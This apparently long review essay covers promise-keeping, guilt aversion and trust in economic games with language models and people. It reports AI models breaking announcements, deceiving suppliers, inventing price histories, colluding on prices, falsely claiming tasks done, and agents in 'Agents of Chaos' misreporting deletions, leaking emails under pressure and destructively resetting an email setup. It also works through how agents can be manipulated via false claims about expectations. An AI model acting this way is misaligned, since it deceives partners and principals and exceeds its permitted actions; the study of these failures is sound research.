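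Breaking an announcement can also help the other players. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama broke its word just as often, but it did so by ordering the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one.

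Some models became more honest with experience. In the restaurant game, all copies of Claude broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second and 12% to 28% in later rounds. In the contribution game, Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke their word at least 97% of the time at first, but this fell to 10% or less. The first rounds, in which Claude almost always broke its word, are the best guide to one-off deals with strangers.

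Greater honesty didn't necessarily make the models more cooperative. When a single Claude played the restaurant game with four copies of GPT-5.2, nearly all of them began by announcing that they would order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but each earned 2 throughout because they had stopped making false promises without starting to make and keep useful ones. A simple penalty for breaking promises could likewise reduce false promises without increasing cooperation.

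A model can do worse in a group that mixes models. A single Llama among four Claudes earned 0.02 a round in the restaurant game, while the Claudes earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama took the others' announcements as commitments, whereas Claude and GPT treated them as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which fits this explanation. But copies of Llama playing together ordered the cheap meal even after announcing the expensive one, so trust in announcements can't fully explain its generosity.

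In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), models also write their own messages, but by default they act first and then send a message before the other player moves. A false message is then a lie about what the model has already done, whereas a broken promise may have been sincere when the model made it. An agent could avoid such lies and still break its promises, or the reverse.

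### Commitments in longer tasks

Newer models still break commitments in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It buys stock from suppliers by email and deals with customers' complaints. According to the company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol sold goods that it had promised to withdraw from sale and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented the terms it had agreed with suppliers and invented a price history by multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds to customers.

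GPT-6 Astra earned the most, $15,515 on average, while Opus 5.5 earned $9,235. Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, so breaking commitments doesn't seem to have been necessary for the highest score. These are only examples from a few runs, and Andon Labs doesn't report what share of its promises each model kept, so we can't compare these results with the rates from the games.

Keeping every commitment would not have been ideal. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its competitive games, and customers would have been better off if it had broken them. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still deceived its suppliers.

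Models sometimes make promises they cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind a user tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes. They tested models on 293 similar requests, including reminders, callbacks and messages to send later. When the models had no tools or information about their limits, four small open models made such promises or falsely said the task was done in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies.

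Even when they had a scheduler, all the models sometimes promised a reminder without scheduling it. Telling models the facts about their situation nearly halved the small models' failures when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Tang and colleagues got better results from a program that checks each reply against the model's tools and has the model rewrite any promise it can't keep.

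A dislike of breaking promises wouldn't prevent these failures, because the model doesn't detect that it is about to break one. The cost *c* in the commitment-based account can only deter an agent that can accurately judge its own abilities and recall what it has said.

### How much models return in trust games

In the usual trust game for language models, the truster sends some money, the researchers triple it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models to predict the share a trustee would return. People return 37.2% on average, slightly more than the third that a truster needs to break even.

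The researchers gave each model five earlier exchanges and asked for a prediction. They used the prediction to simulate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Over many steps, the starting examples lose their influence and the predictions settle around the model's defaults. GPT-4.1's defaults came closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do.

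These predictions describe what models expect of others, and a model could expect generosity while returning nothing itself. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play the trustee, and a statistical model that used GPT-4.1's default assumptions predicted how much it returned with a correlation of 0.82. But the correlation was still 0.79 when the statistical model started from no assumptions, so the link between what GPT-4.1 expects and what it does is weaker than 0.82 suggests.

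In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games with an instruction to be selfish, an instruction to be unselfish, or neither. The instructions affected their choices more than which model was playing or whether the game was repeated. With neither instruction, ChatGPT-4 was more trusting and generous than people, but all three models were less trusting and generous than people when told to be selfish. Their reactions to their partner's earlier moves looked mostly random. Ou and colleagues collected these answers between November 2023 and January 2024, so the levels of trust and generosity are out of date.

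Training also seems to affect how readily models cooperate. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* found that GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded little to incentives, whereas o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff. Models that reason better may therefore be less generous by default.

If a sentence from the principal can make a model selfish, a truster who has seen the model behave well elsewhere has learned little about how it will treat her.

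### A test for guilt aversion

None of these experiments can detect guilt aversion, because either guilt aversion or a dislike of breaking one's word could explain why a model keeps an ordinary promise. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports higher "guilt parameters" for models than for people, but these parameters measure a dislike of receiving more than the other player rather than guilt aversion.

A proper test would hold the payoffs fixed and vary what the partner expects, as Ellingsen and colleagues did with people. The model would be the trustee in the trust game. Before choosing, it would see a note in which the truster gives the chance that it will cooperate as 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The model should know that she didn't expect it to see the note, so that it has no reason to suspect her of exaggerating. She should also be required to take part, because a truster who expects only a 20% chance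 of cooperation would normally stay out.

If the model took at 40% and cooperated at 60%, its guilt sensitivity (θ) would be between about 0.67 and 1. Other motives predict different patterns:

| Motive | Effect of a higher expectation | Effect of the model's own promise, expectation unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | None | None |
| Altruism | None | None |
| Reciprocity | Less cooperation | None |
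| Guilt aversion | More cooperation | None |
| Commitment-based promise-keeping | None | More cooperation |
| Conditional guilt | More cooperation, but only after a promise | More cooperation, unless she expects nothing |

To fill in the last column, the experimenter would let the model write its own message and then randomly vary the truster's expectation, as Ederer and Stremitzer did with their two devices.

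Models are easier to test than people in one respect. The experimenter can give each expectation to a fresh copy that knows nothing of the others, so there is no need to ask one participant the same question 19 times. But a model might respond to the note for reasons unrelated to guilt:

- **It might treat her expectation as a request.** Developers train models to do what people ask. Some copies could therefore see a note from a player whose payoff doesn't depend on their choice. A model that responded just as strongly to that note would not be guilt-averse in the formula's sense, although Attanasi and colleagues found that people do this too.
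- **It might learn from the note what trustees usually do.** The experimenter could prevent this by telling every copy the same true rate of cooperation.
- **It might recognise a famous experiment.** The same choice could appear as a contractor's decision about how hard to work, with different amounts.

The experimenter should also ask separate copies of the model what they think the truster expects. If their answers don't change with the note, unchanged behaviour would show only that the note hadn't affected the model's beliefs about those expectations. Repeating the experiment with an instruction from the principal to maximise profit would show whether the motive persists.

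No published study seems to have run this test on a language model. The closest proposal is *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, which would have models play the same games as people and then fit utility functions, including one for guilt aversion, to their actions and beliefs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* already asks models what they think the other player will do in a trust game. Measuring guilt would also require asking them what the other player expects them to do.

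According to VSE's summary, Stringhi's design doesn't rely directly on second-order beliefs, so it could be useful if a model's answers about those beliefs were unreliable. But the results would be as hard to interpret as they were with people.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' written standards favour keeping one's word. Anthropic's constitution, which explains how its Claude models should act and why, includes keeping commitments among the widely shared norms that Claude should respect by default. The January 2026 version also lists "doing what you say you'll do" among the habits of a good professional.

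OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these is specifically about keeping promises. Honesty rules out making promises the model already intends to break, which would cover most of the broken announcements in the restaurant game. It doesn't clearly rule out making a sincere promise and later breaking it for a better offer. Faithfulness to human intent might even favour breaking it if the principal would gain.

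An honest agent can also avoid disappointing its partner by changing what the partner expects, whereas a guilt-averse agent changes its own behavior to fit those expectations. In the trust game, a trustee who said he would take would disappoint nobody, because the truster would stay out. Honesty alone would therefore prevent betrayal but not produce cooperation, and each player would get 5 instead of 10.

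### Training the motive into a model

A written principle affects behaviour only if training makes the model act on it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report some success with this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). After they trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits.

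For promise-keeping, this suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on training a model with thousands of trust games. Training it on conversations in which it helps people decide whether to keep a difficult promise, and explains why promises matter, might carry over better to its own dealings. Nobody seems to have tried this for promises, and there is reason to doubt that it would be enough. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's judgement is broader and more recent than Kutasov and colleagues' best result, which comes from one test.

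Another method is to train the model on examples of the right choice, which the developer could calculate from a utility function, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* did with a different moral motive. Examples based on guilt aversion would include many cases in which it is right to take from people because they expect little, and the model might learn a more general lesson from them than the developer intended. Examples of promise-keeping avoid this problem if the developer includes only cases where the model has made a promise.

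In reinforcement learning, the developer would instead subtract a penalty whenever the model broke a promise. A checker like the one Tang and colleagues built could do part of the work of recognising promises. It identifies commitments in a reply and checks whether the model could carry them out. It agreed fairly well with human reviewers, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms. False alarms matter more in training than in a warning system, though, because a model penalised for harmless remarks might learn to be vague about everything it intends to do. Tang and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave models a strict written instruction either to use the right tool or to decline. The instruction removed most of the empty promises, but the models also refused more requests they could have fulfilled.

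## How a guilt-averse agent can be exploited through its beliefs

If a developer succeeds in training guilt aversion into an agent, anyone who can change what the agent believes other people expect can change what it does. A taxi ride illustrates how much harm this could do.

### Claims that expectations are high

The agent has 100 units and a guilt sensitivity θ above 1, so it tips whatever it thinks the driver expects. It pays 5 if it thinks he expects 5, but it pays all 100 if he says he was counting on 100 and it believes him. The driver can therefore exploit the agent just by claiming to expect more, and neither the agent nor its principal gets anything for the extra 95.

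The agent may doubt him. Suppose it gives his claim a credence (a subjective probability) of *q*, and otherwise assumes that he expects nothing. If it tips *t*, its expected utility is

(100 − *t*) − θ*q*(100 − *t*) = (100 − *t*)(1 − θ*q*)

When θ*q* is below 1, the agent does best by tipping nothing. When θ*q* is above 1, each unit it hands over spares it more than one unit of expected guilt, so it hands over everything. The driver's claim can therefore be less believable when θ is higher. With a θ of 2, the agent's credence in the claim must be above one half. With a θ of 200, which Nguyen and colleagues gave their agents in the Stag Hunt, it only has to be above 0.5%. Those agents ignored anything a partner said, so this trick wouldn't have worked on them.

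The same holds when the agent has a range of guesses about what the driver expects. It raises its payment until the chance that he expects more falls to 1/θ. With a θ of 2, it pays the median of its guesses. With a θ of 20, it pays enough to be 95% sure of satisfying him. A very guilt-averse agent therefore pays close to the highest amount it thinks the driver might expect.

Larger claims are usually harder to believe, which limits how much the driver can get. Suppose the agent's credence falls linearly from 100% for a claim of 0 to 0% for a claim of 100. The driver can then get just under 50 from an agent with a θ of 2, and just under 95 from one with a θ of 20.

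A sensible agent would also consider why the driver is telling it this. If every driver says 100 whatever he expects, the statement carries no information, and the agent's credence should equal the share of drivers who expect 100. That is enough protection when θ is 2, but an agent with a θ of 200 still pays every driver in full if slightly more than one in 200 expects 100.

Checking whether the driver is lying might not help either. A driver who knows that the agent pays whatever he names will come to expect that amount, which makes his claim true. Since any tip can be an equilibrium, the driver can choose one by speaking first. People seem to resist very high expectations, but the original formula has no such limit.

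The problem is worse for software agents because a claim that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others. Also, if trusters can read θ in the agent's code, exploiters can read it too and work out how convincing they have to be.

Keeping θ below 1 would protect the agent from the taxi driver, because it would never give up a unit just to spare someone a unit of disappointment. The agent could still cooperate in the trust game, where a θ of 0.96 is enough if the truster's decision to trust reveals what she expects. But an agent with a θ of 0.98 would still give up 9 units to do a job for a stranger who falsely claimed to have been expecting the job and to need it to avoid losing 10.

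A manipulator can also exaggerate the harm instead of the expectation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that someone who fears being hurt by a guilt-averse player might say either that her expectations are high or that the hurtful action would harm her a lot. Suppose the agent knows that the driver expects to take home 5, and he claims that his employer keeps half of every tip. If the agent believes him, it thinks it must pay 10 to meet his expectation. Each unit it pays then reduces his shortfall by only half a unit, so the claim will persuade an agent with a θ above 2 to pay.

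### Claims that nobody expects anything

False beliefs can also lead a guilt-averse agent to let people down. Suppose a trustee in the trust game has a θ of 1 and a β of 0.8. Taking is worth 14 − 8 = 6 to him, so he cooperates. If a third party falsely convinces him that the truster hardly expects him to cooperate, and his β falls to 0.2, taking is worth 14 − 2 = 12, so he takes and the truster loses 10.

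The third party might be the agent's own principal. A company that would rather not pay refunds could tell its agent that customers have stopped expecting them. The company wouldn't have to instruct the agent to cheat anyone, and the guilt penalty would still be working as designed.

A high θ does help against claims that understate what someone expects. Suppose the taxi driver expects a tip of 5, the agent knows it, and another passenger says that drivers in this country expect nothing. The agent stops tipping only if its credence in the passenger's claim exceeds 1 − 1/θ, which rises with θ. The next table compares this threshold with the one for an inflated claim.

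| Guilt sensitivity (θ) | Credence needed for "he expects 100" | Credence needed for "he expects nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The two thresholds always add up to 100%, so raising θ to protect partners from being written off also makes the agent easier to overcharge. Lowering θ makes the agent harder to overcharge but gives partners less protection.

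### Lowering expectations instead of meeting them

The agent itself has a reason to influence what others expect. Suppose a customer has already paid and expects a service worth 10, which would cost the agent 8 to provide. With a θ of 1, the agent provides the service, because providing nothing would cause it 10 units of guilt. But if it could first lower her expectation to 2 with a pessimistic message, it would do better to provide nothing and feel 2 units of guilt.

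Whether an agent can reduce its guilt by lowering its partner's expectations depends on which expectations count. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula uses the ones she held before play began, so a later warning doesn't reduce the penalty. If the agent instead uses her current expectations, it can keep lowering them until the moment it lets her down. Even under the original formula, an agent could discourage her before play begins.

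People will pay to avoid being expected to give. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each to divide with a stranger. After each student had chosen a division, but before the stranger knew about it, the researchers let the student take $9 and leave instead, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the money.

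A student who cares only about how much money they and the stranger get should refuse the $9, since they could instead keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Yet 11 of the 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Across both studies, 17 of the 43 students who had planned to give something withdrew their gift this way.

Dana and colleagues explain this with a guilt formula much like the taxi passenger's. Suppose a student thinks the stranger would expect $5. If her guilt sensitivity is above 1, she would give the $5 and keep $5, so she is better off leaving with $9. If it is between 0.2 and 1, she would keep all $10 but feel guilt equivalent to losing more than $1, so leaving is still better. The formula therefore predicts that both generous and selfish students will leave, which is what happened.

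Another 24 students made the same choices in private. The stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained addition to a payment for another task, and so would expect nothing either way. Only one student took the $9. This rules out that people leave simply to escape a difficult decision, or because the researchers offered them the option. The result doesn't show whether they leave to avoid disappointing someone or to avoid looking selfish, because the private version removed both concerns.

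A guilt-averse agent can also be exploited through what it avoids knowing. When Dana, Weber and Kuang let participants avoid learning how their choices affected another person, many did so, and fair behaviour became less common. A later double-blind experiment confirmed the finding.

Under the guilt formula, an agent that calculates correctly has no reason to stay deliberately ignorant of what others expect. If the driver is equally likely to expect 2 or 6, an agent with a θ of 3 tips 6 when it doesn't know which. If it finds out, it tips only 4 on average, so it has a reason to ask.

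However, a program might not calculate that way. It needs a default estimate for when it has no evidence about what a partner expects, and if that default is zero, the agent can avoid guilt by never asking. Training could produce a subtler version of this problem. If training adjusts the agent's estimate of τ along with its choices, learning to underestimate τ reduces the penalty just as well as learning to behave better.

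### Whether people exploit each other's guilt

Psychologists have long reported that people make others feel guilty to get their way, mostly by showing their own suffering. The economist Eric Cardella tested this at the University of Arizona in 2011 with 222 pairs of students, each pair playing a game for money once.

In his trust game, if the truster stays out, she gets $6 and the trustee gets $2. If she trusts him and he cooperates, she gets $10 and he gets $4. If he takes, he gets $6, and she gets either $0 or $6 with equal probability. After trusting, she has a four-in-five chance of learning which amount she would get if he takes. She can then show him the amount or keep it to herself, but she can't lie about it.

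A truster who wanted to exploit the trustee's guilt would reveal what she would get if he took the money when that amount was $0, and hide it when it was $6. Suppose he thinks she expected $8. If he knows that taking would leave her with nothing, he cooperates when his guilt sensitivity θ is above 0.25. If he knows it would leave her with $6, he cooperates only when θ is above 1.

Cardella also ran a version in which the truster couldn't stay out, so that the trustee had no act of trust to repay. The trustees cooperated as follows:

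| What the trustee saw | Truster could stay out | Truster couldn't stay out |
|---|---|---|
| She would get $0 if he took | 3 of 7 | 9 of 23 |
| Nothing | 5 of 40 | 2 of 21 |
| She would get $6 if he took | 0 of 11 | 2 of 22 |

Across both versions, 40% of trustees cooperated when they saw a payoff of $0, compared with 11% when they saw nothing and 6% when they saw a payoff of $6. Showing a low payoff therefore increased cooperation, but withholding a high one made little difference.

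Trusters made surprisingly poor use of this. They showed 70% of the $0 payoffs and 60% of the $6 payoffs, which isn't a significant difference. Their questionnaire answers suggest that some didn't think it would make the trustee feel much guiltier. Cardella also suggests that some may have felt guilty about causing guilt, or wanted to seem honest. An AI agent trained only to earn money would have neither motive, and could learn by trial and error what works.

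When trusters might be able to show their payoff, 52% were willing to trust, compared with 38% when they could not, though the difference is only marginally significant. Those willing to trust were probably too optimistic, because at the rates in the table, even a truster who showed every $0 and hid every $6 would have averaged about $4.90 by trusting, less than the $6 from staying out.

The experiment is weaker evidence about guilt than about pity. A trustee might cooperate because he doesn't want anyone to go home with nothing, whatever the truster had expected, and Cardella acknowledges that his design can't rule this out. The design did largely rule out a dislike of unequal payoffs as the motive, since cooperating left the trustee $6 behind the truster. Trusters couldn't lie, so the results don't show how people respond to exaggeration.

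A later experiment changed what people knew about expectations instead of payoffs. Caria and Fafchamps, in *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, had farmers in rural India contribute to a common fund. In randomly chosen sessions, they told the player at the centre of a network the average contribution the others expected from him. Players often contributed exactly that amount, especially when contributing was cheap, so truthfully telling someone that others expect little can keep his contribution low. Contributions didn't rise overall. Caria and Fafchamps think this helps explain why generosity grows slowly in groups that expect little of it.

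### Blaming an AI agent

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case of people getting concessions from AI agents by blaming them in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a lasting memory. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and email account and could edit its own instructions. Each had an owner, who was its principal.

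For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on a chat server, and many tried to make the agents misbehave. The results are case studies, so they show that certain failures can happen but not how often.

One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi. It had published an account of its first week of work that named six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained publicly. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name or the whole list, which would have put the matter right. The researcher treated this and each later offer as inadequate and pressed for something more. Over the course of the conversation, Ash:

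- showed the researcher the full document
- removed names, email addresses and descriptions of people's research from its memory files
- showed a record of what it had removed, after refusing to reveal the whole file
- offered to delete its main memory file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate
- agreed to leave the server, and stopped helping other people who had nothing to do with the dispute

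Ash made its position worse by saying it had deleted the information when the names were still in its current conversation. When a second researcher noticed this, Ash gave a correct explanation, but it looked like an excuse and gave the first researcher something else to blame Ash for. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, and then replied to the next person who wrote.

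Ash did hold one limit, refusing to delete its memory file entirely when the researcher made that a condition of forgiveness. It kept refusing even when another agent argued that losing its memory wouldn't be so bad. But after promising for over an hour to leave, it agreed to stay as soon as its owner stepped in and said the server belonged to Ash.

In another case, the wrong was only alleged. A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it about emails, rejected the solutions it suggested, and then accused it of violating privacy. Ash apologised. After the researcher pressed it further about time, it handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine.

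In a third case, a researcher Ash didn't work for asked it to keep a secret from its owner, and it promised to, within limits. When she then wanted the email containing the secret deleted, Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It suggested resetting its whole email setup, checked twice that she approved, and did so. Because of this attempt to keep the promise, the owner had to reinstall the email program, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

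The agents resisted many other attempts:

- An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, although the researcher flattered it and then described the task as a harmless exercise.
- Jarvis, another agent running on Kimi, wouldn't alter stored emails directly, despite repeated arguments that its owner must have intended it to.
- An agent refused to pass harmful instructions on to other agents, however the researcher disguised them.
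- Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their owner and to have lost control of his accounts. They then checked by asking the account that was supposedly stolen, which would have been useless if the story had been true.
- Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira became more cautious.

Shapira and colleagues contrast the impersonation attempt with the first case and argue that blame worked on Ash because Ash had done something wrong. That may be right, but the cases also differ in the model, the kind of pressure and what the researcher wanted. None of the failed attempts relied on blame, so they don't show that any agent can withstand it.

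### Guilt, deference or compliance

Ash's behaviour looks like guilt, but at least two other explanations fit. Training may have taught the model to give way to anyone who seems upset, because the people who rated its answers preferred to be soothed (trained deference). Or the model may do more or less what anyone asks, whether or not they are upset (plain compliance).

Shapira and colleagues favour an explanation close to trained deference. They suggest that training a model to be helpful and to respond to distress made the exploitation possible. They also observe that the agents had no reliable way to rank their obligations to different people and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last.

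Several details count against Ash being guilt-averse in the economists' sense. The formula's penalty is zero once the partner has what she originally expected, so a demand for further amends shouldn't increase it. A guilt-averse agent would also have cared about the other people on the server, who expected help and stopped getting it. And Ash dropped its promise to leave as soon as its owner objected, although this did nothing for the researcher it had wronged. Its duty to its owner may have outweighed its guilt, however.

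Plain compliance also explains much of the agents' behavior. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for people who weren't their owner, without being blamed for anything and often for no evident reason. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, the agents had instructions to help any researcher who asked for help with everyday administrative work. An agent that gives a list of emails to someone who says he needs it urgently might be reading that instruction too broadly.

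Experimenters could separate the three by changing one feature of the situation at a time and measuring how much the agent concedes.

| Change | Guilt aversion | Trained deference | Plain compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did nothing wrong, but the person is just as upset | Concedes less | No change | No change |
| The agent did wrong, but the person asks calmly | No change | Concedes less | No change |
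| The person had expected less from the agent beforehand | Concedes less | No change | No change |
| The person is upset but asks for nothing | Still makes amends | Still tries to soothe | Does nothing |

Part of this experiment has been run. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues told pairs of identical models how a round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, so the researchers decided who had wronged whom. Each model chose whether to apologise and gave a reason. After seeing the other's decision, it chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In some versions, a model that apologised could also take over part of its partner's penalty.

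Apologies were a poor sign of guilt. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like guilty agents. When either model had defected against a cooperator and offered compensation with its apology, both players cooperated in the next round. This did not happen when Claude or Mistral offered compensation with an apology.

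Ash's apologies are therefore weak evidence of its motive, though Ash ran on a different model. Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't vary how upset the partner was or what it had expected, so their experiment covers only the first row of the table.

*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) had language models negotiate as buyers and sellers, with one side instructed to show a particular emotion. Sellers made larger concessions to angry buyers, even when the sellers had done nothing to wrong them. This fits deference rather than guilt, but it also fits ordinary bargaining, since a seller may think an angry buyer is about to leave. Anger wasn't a good strategy overall, because angry buyers seldom reached a deal. Happy buyers got smaller concessions but made the most deals.

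Ash couldn't easily walk away from its critic, and an agent in that position is more vulnerable to displays of anger than a seller is. If deference explains what happened to Ash, an agent can be exploited this way even without a guilt penalty, and removing one wouldn't make it safe. Adding a penalty would create another weakness, because manipulators could then gain by calmly lying about what they had expected.

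## Guilt between people and machines

When an agent deals with a person, the person's conscience matters as well as the agent's, and people seem to feel less guilt towards machines than towards other people. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) report this finding in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly when some of the other players are artificial.

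### How people treat a cooperative machine

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested American participants and found that expecting machines to cheat does not fully explain why people cheat them.

In their trust game, each player gets 30 points if the truster stays out. If she trusts the other player and he cooperates, each gets 70. If he doesn't cooperate, he gets 100 and she gets nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Some participants faced another person, and others faced a program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues later ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The table shows how often participants cooperated.

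| Game | US, with a person | US, with a program | Japan, with a person | Japan, with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, as truster | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, as trustee | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | not run | not run |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | not run | not run |

The Americans trusted a program about as often as a person, and about as many trustees expected trust from a program (83%) as from a person (79%). But trustees cooperated less than half as often with a program that had trusted them as with a person who had. In the Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner lowers one's own payoff, the Americans treated programs and people much the same, so they weren't just trying to beat the machine.

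In another game, the partner had taken a risk that could benefit only the participant. Among the Americans who could then repay the favour, 43% did so when the partner was a person and 22% when it was a program. Those who didn't repay it felt significantly less guilty if the partner was a program.

In the later study, American and Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt from 0 to 6. Americans averaged 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was a program. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting a program and reported similar guilt after exploiting a person.

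These ratings fit the idea that guilt restrains people in Japan from exploiting machines, but they don't prove it. Participants gave them after the game, and the ratings presumably left out those who would have felt guiltiest, because they had cooperated. People in Japan may also exploit machines somewhat more than they exploit other people. Japanese trustees cooperated with programs ten percentage points less often than with people, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference between the two countries in the trust game is better established.

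Americans might treat programs worse because they think a program expects nothing (β = 0 in the guilt formula) or because they don't care about disappointing one (θ = 0). Karpus and colleagues asked trustees what they thought the program would do, but not what they thought it expected of them, so the experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to developers because an agent could correct the first problem by saying what it expects, but not the second.

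A third possibility is that people saw no victim, since a program has no use for money. Yet American trustees still exploited the program when the researchers told them that it earned money for an institution. This suggests that people may also exploit real agents, whose losses fall on their principals. They might do so less if they were told that a particular person would bear the loss. The 2025 study cites research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined how much money another person received.

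### When only the agent has a conscience

Weak human guilt matters to an agent mainly when the agent is the truster, because a trustee moves last. In Karpus and colleagues' game, trusting earns more points on average than staying out if the trustee is more than 43% likely to cooperate. At the rates in the table, a person should trust an American trustee, but a program should not, because it would average 24 points by trusting and get 30 by staying out. A program should trust a Japanese trustee, which would earn it an average of 39 points.

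If programs act on these figures, Americans lose too. Each player gets 30 when both could have had 70.

A guilt-averse agent might still trust the Americans. Most of them expected the program to trust them, and most went on to take the money. If they had planned to take it, they expected about 80 points on average, so an agent that stayed out would leave them about 50 points short. A guilt sensitivity (θ) of about one eighth would be enough to make the agent trust them, although two thirds of them would leave it with nothing. The formula gives weight to a person's expectations even when that person expects to profit by cheating the agent.

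Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude from their simulations that when a partner defects without showing guilt, an agent should either feel none itself or be relieved of it without penalty. An agent would have difficulty applying this to people, because it sees only what they type, and a person can easily type an apology without feeling guilty. A person's conduct would be better evidence, but in a one-time deal the agent sees it too late.

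Penalties could make up for some of the missing guilt. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. But penalties can't deter cheating that nobody can verify.

### Talking to a machine before playing

Conversation can remove the difference between how people treat machines and how they treat each other, at least when they expect to meet the same partner again. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it, and in 84% when they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated with it 85% of the time, about eight percentage points more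 than with another person.

People's cooperation with GPT-5.2 doesn't show that they felt guilty about cheating it. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and GPT-5.2 mostly copied its partner's last move. Against such a partner, always cooperating earns 150 points on average, while always defecting earns 105. A selfish person would therefore cooperate too, and the chat may simply have made that clear.

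Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate. But this figure combines promises by people and by GPT-5.2 to cooperate as long as the other did. According to the study's message counts, people made only about 5% of these promises when they could chat once per game and about 2% when they could chat before every round. The figure is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 kept its word in this game, but hardly any evidence that people did. When cooperation broke down despite chat before every round, the person had defected first 95% of the time.

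GPT-5.2's record here is also a poor guide to whether it will keep its promises elsewhere, since it often broke them in Shi and colleagues' group games. A person who learned to trust it in a two-player repeated game could be badly disappointed in another setting.

### Whether a machine's promise earns trust

*Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021) tested promises from a machine in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, with euros instead of dollars. Each of 162 students in Pisa played the truster once. The trustee was a lifelike female robot, a plain box with a speaker, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both. The trustee spoke one sentence from the original experiment, either a promise to cooperate or a statement with no promise.

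| Trustee | Trusted without a promise | Trusted after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

None of these increases is statistically significant. Promises seemed to matter more to students who rated the trustee as human-like. Among them, trust in the robot rose from 85% to 100%, and trust in the actress from 53% to 86%. Promises from the box made no difference even to the students who rated it most human-like.

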